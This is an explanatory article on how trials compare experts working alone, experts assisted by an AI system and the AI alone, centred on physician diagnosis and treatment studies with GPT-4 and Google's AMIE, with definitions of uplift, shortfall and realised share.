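# When an AI system alone outperforms experts working with the same AI

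## How experts with AI are compared with the AI alone

People who work with an AI system sometimes score lower than the system does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty US physicians worked through written patient cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% on the same cases. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with other physicians, students in a hacking competition and security analysts, with mixed results.

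### Three scores and the gaps between them

A full comparison needs three numbers from one set of tasks. The unassisted score, H, is how well people do the task without the AI. The assisted score, T, is how well people do it with the AI available to them. The standalone score, A, is how well the AI does it with no person steering it beyond the initial set-up. (Somebody always writes the first prompt, so A contains a little human skill too.)

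Uplift, T − H, is the gain people get from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term presupposes that people improve, and some safety bodies reserve it for help to people who want to do harm. Here it applies to any user and can be zero or negative. The shortfall, A − T, is how far assisted people trail the AI alone.

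A study can find both a substantial uplift and a large shortfall. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws in a piece of software and asks its analysts to look for them. The analysts find 40 working alone and 60 with an AI system, while the system alone finds 90. The uplift is 20 flaws, a 50% increase, and the shortfall from the system's own result is 30. A manager who saw only the analysts' results with and without the system would be pleased with the purchase and wouldn't know about the shortfall.

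The realised share is the part of the AI's advantage over unassisted people that assisted people obtain, (T − H) / (A − H). It is meaningful only when A exceeds H. In the invented company it is 20/50, or 40%. Because uplift and shortfall add up to A − H, the share is also the uplift divided by their sum. A negative share means that access to the AI made people perform worse. The measure is unstable when A and H are close. For example, with H at 70, A at 72 and T at 75, the share is 250%, and a point or two of noise in any score would change it greatly.

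Complementarity means that assisted people outperform both the AI alone and people alone, so T exceeds both H and A. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human–AI synergy" and calls the weaker result, T above H, "human augmentation". It describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, but only one found synergy. The table compares them with the physicians and the invented company.

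| Task | H | T | A | Uplift | Shortfall | Realised share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted flaws | 40 | 60 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 40% | invented |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74 | 76 | 92 | 2 | 16 | 11% | Goh and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 69 | 73 | 14 | 4 | 78% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 90 | 73 | 9 | −17 | none, as H exceeds A | Vaccaro and colleagues |

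*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, but some researchers also report its size. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on restocking decisions, people working with a language model averaged 0.534 on the study's performance scale, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of people alone and the model alone.

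People and machines tend to get different cases wrong, which is a good reason to hope for complementarity. Suppose analysts answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong on only 4% of questions (0.4 × 0.1), so a team that always picked the right answer of the two would score 96%. But it is difficult to tell which answer is right when they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that complementarity depends on one party's ability to notice and correct the other's errors. On average, the teams that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed scored below the better of the two parties.

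### What a trial with two groups of people measures

Most of the evidence on assisted people comes from randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare their scores. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ in little else, so the difference in scores estimates the effect of access to the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies of this kind, 15 of which compared people given access to a language model with a control group.

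Such a trial yields H, T and the uplift. The uplift is the effect of having access to the AI, which may differ from the effect of using it well or at all. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the physicians who had GPT-4 all tried it, but the researchers deliberately let them decide how far to rely on it. H also depends on what other tools the control group has. The control physicians could consult Google and UpToDate, a clinical reference service. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about programmers, who had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants. A true H becomes harder to measure as AI features spread through ordinary software, and participants in the control group can often open a chatbot on their own.

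Researchers get the AI-alone score by running the model on the same tasks, often as an addition to the main trial. Because the model isn't randomly assigned to a group as participants are, randomisation protects the comparison between experts with and without AI from hidden differences between groups, but not the comparison between experts with AI and the AI alone. In a secondary analysis, Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone by running one prompt per case in three separate sessions. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary between sessions, but not how much the result would change with another prompt or another person setting the model up. By contrast, each human group had 25 people, so its results reflect variation between them. Goh and colleagues did guard against one bias by mixing the model's answers with the physicians' before grading, so that the graders did not know which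 were which.

Studies often don't measure how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that studies measuring performance with generative AI tend to report results only for people alone and people with AI. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing comparison afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on cash bail saw a risk score's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The score is a formula based on nine facts about criminal history and age, and the researchers could compute its recommendation for every case, whether or not the judge saw it. But they could not observe how a person held to cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Their method therefore gives a single estimate of the effect of showing the recommendation,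 but only upper and lower bounds on how well the formula would have done alone.

In the bail trial, the judge went against the formula's recommendation in about 30% of cases, and seeing it produced roughly zero uplift in the judge's accuracy, as in the physician trial. But the formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, so the judge had little to gain by following its advice, whereas the physicians left most of their model's ability unused. This difference is visible only when the score for the AI alone (A) is reported alongside the scores for the expert alone (H) and the expert with AI (T).

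### What counts as the same AI

A shortfall is informative only if the people and the standalone run had the same AI, and using the same model isn't enough to ensure that. Much recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans and acts over many steps by itself; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model in a good scaffold can run code, read the error message and try again, while the same model in a chat window needs a person to do those things. If participants get the chat window and the standalone run gets the scaffold, part of the shortfall is due to the difference in equipment.

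A same-AI comparison therefore holds five things equal.

- **Model.** Providers update models without notice. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw the "exact same model" begin to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. A standalone run from a different month may be a run of a different system.
- **Tools.** Both sides need the same search, code execution and specialist software.
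- **Information.** Both sides should see the same files and case notes. Equal information can still flatter the model, as when clinicians have already boiled a patient down to a page of text.
- **Time.** Goh and colleagues gave physicians an hour for up to six cases. A limit like that binds people much more tightly than it binds a model.
- **Attempts.** Several tries can transform a score.

An agent that solves a task with probability p on each independent try will solve it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time succeeds at least once in five tries 83% of the time. How useful this is depends on whether someone can tell which try worked. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a security contest in which solving a challenge reveals a secret string that earns points, the string proves which try worked. A physician with five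 different diagnoses has no equivalent proof, so someone must still choose among them.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, context, tools and repeated attempts. A researcher who spends a week improving the prompt for the standalone run and then hands participants a blank chat box has elicited the model only in the standalone run. People also need help to perform at their best with the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, draws on interviews in which many researchers said that participants "underuse" the AI, for instance because they do not know that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed and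 found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Comparisons can also be unfair to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes some in which people get instructions and practice rounds while the model gets no examples.

One recent test comes close to matched conditions. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in building business software agents, two people attempted each task under a soft four-hour limit. They had the same simulated client to question, the same development environment and the same grading as the AI agent, and they could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The AI agent scored below the better of the two human attempts on most tasks. The paper calls this a human baseline, but it measures people working with an AI assistant. The comparison doesn't include people working without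 one, so it can't show how much the assistant helped. Using the better of two attempts also sets a higher bar than using the average.

### Why the difference matters to defenders

Defenders here are people who protect computer systems, such as analysts who find, triage or fix security flaws. Defensive uplift is the uplift they get from AI. Developers and governments increasingly want to know how much a new model helps attackers and defenders before they decide how to release it. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were about misuse by attackers.

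Assessing a model before deployment is difficult because the AI's performance alone can be measured quickly, but the performance of experts working with it takes longer to measure. METR (2026) published lessons from a biology trial during which four new frontier models came out, and pointed out that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, while a careful trial can take many weeks. An assessor in a hurry will have benchmark results, which measure the AI alone, and will be tempted to treat them as forecasts of what people will achieve with it. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks.

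At the invented company, analysts working with the system find 60 of the 100 flaws. An assessor who knew only that the system alone finds 90 might mistakenly credit the analysts with 90. An attacker who runs the same system as an agent finds 90, including at least 30 that the analysts missed. Attackers who work through a chat window would also find fewer than the system does alone, so the gap between attackers and defenders arises when one side lets the system run on its own and the other does not.

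Many defenders have reasons not to let an AI system run alone. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must steer, check or approve what the system does, for example by reading each proposed fix before it reaches a live server. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, and Ben-Michael and colleagues observe that this remains common where stakes are high, sometimes because the law requires it. An average score can also understate a reviewer's value. A reviewer who slightly lowers the number of correct fixes, but stops the one change in a thousand that would take down a hospital's network, may well be worth having.

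## Two physician trials in which the model alone scored highest

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in the last weeks of 2023. They recruited physicians through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Of the 50 who took part, 26 were attendings and 24 were residents, who are still in training. Most worked in internal medicine. Fourteen had used the chatbot once or never, and only 8 used it every week. In the hour available, they completed 244 cases in total, a median of five each.

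### Scoring the physicians' reasoning

The six cases came from a set of 105, all based on real patients, used in a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The cases had never been published, so they can't have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers avoided simple cases and extremely rare diseases, and they rewrote phrases that would give the answer away, for example by describing "livedo reticularis" as a purple, red, lacy rash. Each vignette, or written case summary, gave the patient's history, physical examination and test results.

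Physicians then filled in a grid with their three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders gave a point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two points each for its supporting and opposing findings, up to two for the final diagnosis, and further points for the next steps. The trial's main outcome was the percentage of available points earned. Two physicians graded each answer independently and met to settle any difference above 10%. Agreement among the graders was fairly good, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

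Goh and colleagues wanted to grade the reasoning as well as the answer, so the final diagnosis carries only 2 points, while the findings for and against three diagnoses carry up to 12. An empty box scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. GPT-4's median of 92% therefore means that it filled the grid with nearly everything the graders were looking for, not that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly. A language model can write out a full set of findings in seconds, whereas the physicians had to type theirs and spent about nine minutes on a case. Some of the gap may come from more thorough writing rather than better diagnosis.

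### What access to GPT-4 changed

The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the scores overlapped widely. The middle half ran from 66% to 87% with GPT-4 and from 63% to 84% without it. Using a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in physicians' skill and case difficulty, the researchers estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −4 to 8.

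The researchers sized the trial so it would probably detect an effect of 8 points, but it was likely to miss a smaller one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that access to GPT-4 makes no difference. The results for the final diagnosis alone also don't rule out a benefit. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

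Physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for those without it. After adjustment, they were 82 seconds faster, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower, so it is unclear from this trial whether GPT-4 saved time.

The subgroups differed little. The estimated effect was 3 points for residents (−6 to 11) and half a point for attendings. The published interval for attendings, −9 to 1, is so lopsided around that estimate that it looks like a misprint. Physicians who already used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points (−7 to 16), while those who used it less lost half a point (−8 to 7). This difference is only weak evidence that practice helps, because the more frequent users included just 9 physicians with GPT-4 and 12 without, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

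### How firm the AI-alone result is

To test GPT-4 by itself, the researchers wrote a zero-shot prompt, meaning instructions without worked examples, and improved it over several rounds. One of them entered this prompt with each case and left the model's answers unaltered. They ran each of the six cases three times and counted all 18 answers instead of picking the best of three, so the repeated runs gave GPT-4 no advantage. The prompt did give GPT-4 an advantage when it worked alone, because the physicians wrote their own prompts without any training.

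The comparison was exploratory, and it formally tested GPT-4 alone only against the control group. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than these physicians, who worked without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. In their discussion, Goh and colleagues write that the model did significantly better than both groups of physicians, but their results include no test of the shortfall, which is the difference between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who had it.

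A later paper makes a rough estimate possible. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six vignettes to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and compared it with the earlier scores using a similar regression. They estimated that o1-preview scored 4.4 points above GPT-4 alone and 18.6 points above physicians with GPT-4. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels out o1-preview and puts GPT-4 alone about 14 points above the physicians who were using it. (The same subtraction for the control group gives 15.8 points, very close to the 16 that Goh and colleagues found.)

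If the uncertainty is as large as in the comparison with the control group (14 points either way), the interval for the shortfall runs from about 0 to 28 points. A shortfall of the estimated size would matter a great deal in practice, but it is barely distinguishable from zero in this trial. Even the stronger o1-preview did not clearly beat the assisted physicians by this method, because the interval around its 18.6-point lead ran from −2.0 to 39.3.

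The intervals are wide mainly because the regression treats the three runs of GPT-4 as three attempts by a single participant. Unusually strong and weak physicians tend to cancel out within a group, but a single participant might be exceptional, and the calculation has to allow for that. More runs of GPT-4 would barely narrow the intervals.

This choice was better than treating 18 answers as if they came from 18 independent participants, but it may be too cautious. GPT-4 isn't a random draw from a population of similar models, and a hospital that buys GPT-4 gets the exact model tested in the trial. The small number of cases is a larger worry for that hospital, because one vignette that happened to suit GPT-4 would make up a sixth of the evidence.

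Goh and colleagues conclude that giving physicians access to a language model won't by itself improve their diagnostic reasoning. This matters because many health systems were already offering chatbots with little or no training in how to use them. The researchers also warn against treating the AI-alone score as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the vignettes, so the trial didn't test whether GPT-4 could interview a patient or decide what to examine. It also didn't measure whether better scores lead to better outcomes for patients.

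### Prompting as an explanation

The researchers had not expected GPT-4 to outscore the physicians who were using it. Ethan Goh, one of the lead authors, said in Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy* that the team was also surprised that those physicians did not improve significantly. In the paper, they suggest that prompting may be the reason, since a model's output depends heavily on how the user words the request. They propose training physicians to write prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software.

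The trial compared physicians who had access to the model with physicians who did not. Neither group received training or a ready-made prompt, so the trial offers no direct evidence for or against this explanation. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why physicians failed to reproduce the model's advantage, and he treats the proposed explanations as hypotheses. He also credits the researchers with the idea that physicians anchored on their first impressions, but the trial paper does not propose it. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, add that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause either.

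The physicians' saved chats provide some indirect evidence. GPT-4 alone always received the whole vignette, while physicians decided how much of it to enter. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) therefore expected physicians who entered more to score higher. After interviewing 22 physicians, they distinguished four habits: pasting in the whole case, pasting in selected parts, summarising it, and typing short queries as if into a search engine. They then sorted 95 completed cases from the diagnostic trial, and 158 from a separate trial on treatment decisions, by the habit the physician had followed.

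No habit was associated with higher scores. Physicians who pasted in the whole case gave GPT-4 the same information it had when working alone, but they did no better than the others. This counts against the idea that GPT-4 lost its advantage only because physicians gave it fragments of the case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because physicians chose their own approach and may, for example, have pasted in the whole text when a case baffled them. Siden and colleagues warn of a high risk of such confounding.

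They also tried to classify how physicians worded their instructions, but could not do so reliably from the chats. Whether prompt wording explains the result, as Goh and colleagues suggested, therefore remains open. The chats do show a simpler contributor, which is that on four of the six diagnostic cases, one or two physicians in the GPT-4 group never consulted the model. Their scores still count towards the result for physicians with AI.

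### Google's trial on published cases

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google (2025) found a similar ordering with a different model and a much larger set of cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model with further training on medical text. The trial used 302 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2013 and 2023. These cases are known for being difficult, and each ends with a confirmed diagnosis.

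Twenty internists, with a median of nine years' experience, worked in pairs. Both members of a pair read the same case, and each listed three to ten possible diagnoses without any aids. Each then revised their list. One, chosen at random, could use internet search and the usual reference works, and the other could also use AMIE. For each case, one specialist who had read the full report graded the lists without knowing where each had come from.

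The main measure was top-10 accuracy, the percentage of lists that contained the correct final diagnosis among up to ten entries. McDuff and colleagues also report top-1 accuracy, which counts only lists that put the correct diagnosis first.

| Who made the list | Top-10 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without aids | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
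| Clinicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped the clinicians write better lists. It helped more than its 7.3-point lead over search suggests, because the clinicians who went on to use AMIE happened to start with weaker lists. After consulting AMIE, they added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 20.5 points. Clinicians who used search added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of 8.3 points.

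AMIE mostly helped clinicians include the correct diagnosis somewhere in their list. They ranked it first hardly more often than clinicians with search did. On the 33 paediatric cases, which were outside the internists' field, top-10 accuracy was 30.3% with AMIE and 33.3% with search, although AMIE alone reached 45.5%.

The shortfall in top-10 accuracy was also 7.3 points, or 22 cases out of 302. The realised share is 71% if the unassisted baseline is the clinicians' first lists, and 50% if it is the lists they made with search. The 50% figure is the fairer comparison with the 11% in the GPT-4 trial, because the control group there could also search.

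McDuff and colleagues don't report a test of this shortfall. They tested AMIE's top-10 accuracy against that of clinicians without aids. Against clinicians using AMIE, they tested only a five-point rating of how appropriate the lists were. AMIE averaged 4.34 and the clinicians 4.06, a statistically significant difference. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of lists as unrelated gives an interval of about −1 to 15 points for the difference in top-10 accuracy. Accounting for the fact that both sets cover the same cases would probably narrow the interval, but the amount depends on case-by-case results.

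AMIE's training data may also have included some of the answers. In the trial's preprint, which has the same title, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) report searching the model's original training data for 512-character passages that matched the case reports. They found at least one match for 51 of the 302 cases, and none for cases published in 2022 or 2023. On a small subset without overlap, AMIE alone scored 55.4% and clinicians using it scored 52.3%, a gap of 3.1 points, or about two cases. This doesn't show that memorization caused the larger gap, since chance differences between the subsets could also explain it, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 7.3 points.

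List length could also have helped AMIE, which always listed ten diagnoses, while clinicians using it listed a median of eight. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis. But when the researchers cut AMIE's lists to the length of the clinicians' lists, its accuracy was 59.4%, practically unchanged. AMIE alone also scored higher even though it had only the text of each report, while the clinicians could see the images and tables too.

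### Comparing the two designs

The two trials differ in almost everything that could affect how much of a model's ability reaches the people who use it.

| | Goh and colleagues | McDuff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6, never published | 302, all published |
| Clinicians | 50, including residents | 20 qualified internists |
| Procedure | One answer per case | One answer without aids, then a revision |
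| Access to the model | Ordinary chat window | Chat window with the case already loaded and a suggested first question |
| Score | Points for diagnoses, evidence and next steps | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list |
| AI alone tested against assisted clinicians | No | Only on appropriateness |

Clumsy first prompts can hardly explain why the clinicians in Google's trial scored lower with AMIE than AMIE did alone. The case was preloaded, so they didn't have to decide what to paste in or how to begin. The suggested first question asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them, which is close to the prompt that AMIE received when it worked alone. The shortfall must therefore arise largely after the model has answered, when a clinician decides which suggestions to keep.

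Google's clinicians obtained 50% of the available advantage, while the physicians with GPT-4 obtained only 11%. The scoring could explain this difference just as well as the better interface. A clinician who doubts a suggestion from AMIE can add it at the bottom of a list of ten without penalty and get full credit if it is right. A physician in the other trial had to reduce the list to three, argue for and against each, and commit to one. The Google trial's top-1 results fit this explanation. When only the first diagnosis counts, the share falls from 50% to 18%, with the clinicians using search as the baseline.

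McDuff and colleagues base their own explanation on interviews with five of the clinicians. Clinicians filtered AMIE's suggestions and tended to stay close to their first lists, which the design may have encouraged by making everyone write a list before seeing the model's. The clinicians also said that their follow-up questions could mislead AMIE, and that they wanted it to flag uncertain answers. The trial tested none of these possible causes.

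The researchers are as careful as Goh and colleagues about what a high standalone score means. The journal's case reports contain enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, but clinicians have no such account when a patient first arrives. The cases are also chosen for their difficulty, so they are a poor guide to everyday complaints. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employed everyone who wrote the paper. This calls for some caution about the large benefit of AMIE over search, though a company selling an assistant has no obvious interest in finding that clinicians don't use its full ability.

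### Both models are now historical

The GPT-4 of late 2023 and the version of AMIE built on PaLM 2 are several generations old, and current models are far stronger. Even o1-preview, which has also long been superseded, was a clear advance. Brodeur and colleagues found that on 70 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Its median score on the six vignettes from the GPT-4 trial was 97%, so those vignettes are too easy to distinguish well between better models.

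The same team also tested o1, the full version of that model, on unedited emergency records, which partly answers the objection about tidy vignettes. *Science* published the final version of the study in April 2026. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the study covers 76 emergency cases, and the model gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Adam Rodman, who worked on both this study and the GPT-4 trial, stressed in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model handled the messy data of a real emergency department. However, it relied on notes written by nurses and physicians, who had already examined and questioned the patients.

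Brodeur and colleagues tested unassisted physicians and the newer model alone, but not physicians working with the model. Their study therefore can't show whether assisted physicians' shortfall grew or shrank as models improved. In some later trials, assisted physicians caught up with the model.

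## Later clinical trials in which assisted physicians caught up

While the GPT-4 diagnostic trial was under way, the same research group began a second trial, on treatment decisions. This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. An overlapping team later redesigned how clinicians used GPT-4 and tested the new approach on the original diagnostic cases. Those clinicians scored within a few points of the model.

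### Treatment decisions with GPT-4

Management reasoning is how physicians decide what to do for a patient, such as which tests to order, which treatment to start, or whether to wait. These decisions often have no single right answer. A 2 cm nodule in the upper lung might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, and for repeat scans in a patient with a limited life expectancy.

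In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 physicians and gave half of them GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to five cases based on real patients. Physicians received the facts of each case in stages and couldn't change earlier answers after seeing the next stage. For each case, five experts agreed on the reasonable answers and how many points each would earn. One case, about a 72-year-old who develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, offered 23 points for the initial tests, the decision on blood thinners and the plan for monitoring. Scores were low because the experts tried to include every acceptable answer, so a score of 40% doesn't mean a physician passed or failed.

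Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, which the researchers ran five times on each case, averaged 43.7%. The assisted physicians scored an estimated 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the confidence interval ranged from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

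Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case (17 to 221 seconds) than those without it, who averaged eleven and a half minutes. Taking more time may improve anyone's score, with or without a model. Longer answers could also have raised scores, because the graders gave points for right answers and deducted none for wrong ones. The researchers estimated the benefit of GPT-4 at 5.4 points after adjusting for time and 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7) after adjusting for answer length.

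These adjustments don't fully separate the effect of GPT-4's advice from its side effects. A physician who adds a sensible test that GPT-4 suggested makes the answer both longer and better, and the adjustment for length removes part of that improvement. For a cleaner check, Goh and colleagues (2025) suggest that future trials add a third group of physicians who must pause and reconsider without a model. To check for dangerous advice that the scores might not reflect, one reviewer rated every answer for possible harm without knowing who wrote it. Potentially severe harm was about equally common with GPT-4 (7.7% of answers) and without it (7.5%).

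### What differed from the diagnostic trial

Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 2 points (−4 to 8) in the diagnostic trial and by 6.5 points in the management trial. The intervals overlap, and the difference between the gains is roughly 4.5 points (about −3 to 12), so the two effects are not clearly different. The management trial had nearly twice as many physicians, so it could detect a benefit that the diagnostic trial would probably have missed.

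GPT-4's own lead over unassisted physicians changed more, falling from 16 points on the diagnostic cases to 7.3 on the management cases, with an interval from −0.7 to 15.4 for the latter. A smaller lead means a smaller shortfall even if physicians use the model no better than before. The estimated shortfall fell from 14 points to 1 between the trials. Roughly 9 points of that drop come from GPT-4's smaller lead, and only 4 or 5 from the larger uplift. This split is only a rough guide because the two scoring scales differ, but it suggests that the physicians caught up largely because GPT-4 wasn't far ahead on the management cases.

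The subject of the questions is a less convincing explanation. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) take the two trials as a sign that language models may help more with planning treatment than with diagnosis. But the management trial also included some diagnostic questions, on which GPT-4 raised scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), compared with 6.1 points (2.5 to 9.7) on the management questions.

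Preparation may have mattered a little. Physicians in the management trial got basic instruction in using GPT-4 and technical support during the session, but no training in writing good prompts. They were also slightly more practised, with 24% using the chatbot weekly, compared with 16% in the diagnostic trial. Barone and colleagues list the task, the available information, the scoring and the style of interaction as possible reasons for the contrast. Neither trial varied any of these on its own, so the data can't show which one mattered.

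### A workflow built on two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, kept the diagnostic trial's six vignettes and scoring grid but changed how clinicians worked with GPT-4. They wrote a long system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) telling GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner, and did not retrain the model. Seventy clinicians, 39 residents and 31 attendings, took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

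The researchers assigned 43 clinicians to use GPT-4 as a second opinion. Each case then went through five steps.

1. The clinician read the case and filled in the grid with the help of search and reference works, but no AI.
2. The clinician pasted the case and these answers into GPT-4.
3. GPT-4, under instructions to set the clinician's answers aside at first, gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps.
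4. GPT-4 combined the two opinions in a table. This showed whether each diagnosis came from the clinician, from GPT-4 or from both, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it.
5. The clinician could discuss the case with GPT-4, and then kept or revised the original answers.

The other 27 clinicians used GPT-4 as a first opinion. They pasted in only the case, read GPT-4's analysis and then wrote their answers, and they could ask for the combined table. Therefore, only the second-opinion group formed a judgement before seeing GPT-4's.

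Clinicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they saw GPT-4's assessment after making their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The adjusted gains were 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), respectively. The abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, but that figure is a rounded median, while the clinicians' scores are means. GPT-4's mean was 87%, so the assisted clinicians scored 5 and 2 points below it, rather than 8 and 5.

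| Trial | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone | Shortfall | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chat (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 16 | 11% |
| Management, ordinary chat | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 0.7 | 91% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 second | 75 | 82 | 87 | 5 | 58% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 first | 75 | 85 | 87 | 2 | 83% |

The 91% in the management trial is the least certain of these shares, because GPT-4's lead over unassisted physicians there could have been close to zero.

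The redesigned trial allows an unusually close comparison between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it. The researchers took a random sample of 30 analyses that GPT-4 had already given to clinicians in the first-opinion group and had them graded like any other answer. A clinician in that group who copied the model's opening analysis would have averaged about 87%. If anything, this score understates GPT-4's performance, because the model listed seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three, whereas a clinician could pick the best three from the list.

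The unassisted score comes from the answers that the second-opinion group wrote before consulting GPT-4, so that group's 6.8-point gain is a before-and-after comparison of the same people. Part of that gain may come from taking a second look, since nobody revised their answers without GPT-4. The 9.9-point gain is more reliable because it compares two randomly assigned groups, although clinicians who knew they could revise later may have put less effort into their first attempt.

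Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design. They point out that GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, with medians of 92% and 89.5%, so a stronger model can't be the reason. But other things had also changed. Only six of the 70 clinicians had never used generative AI. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the case, and the procedure had every clinician consult GPT-4, which some physicians in the earlier trial had not done. No group used an ordinary chat window, so the trial can't show that the combined table made the difference. The clinicians for whom the table was optional scored at least as high as the second-opinion group. GPT-4 was supposed to show that group the table every time but left it out in 10% of cases.

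Training physicians to use a language model doesn't always bring them level with the model alone. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 27.5 points higher with a language model than without one, but the model alone scored 11.5 points above the assisted physicians (5.5 to 17.5).

### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

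Everett and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the performance of clinicians and that of GPT-4 alone, and the same was true of physicians in the management trial. Such a result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially in a small study.

Showing equivalence requires a different test. Researchers decide how big a difference would still be negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the management trial would not show equivalence, because its interval extends to physicians scoring 9.0 points below GPT-4. A difference that large would matter to a hospital choosing between the two.

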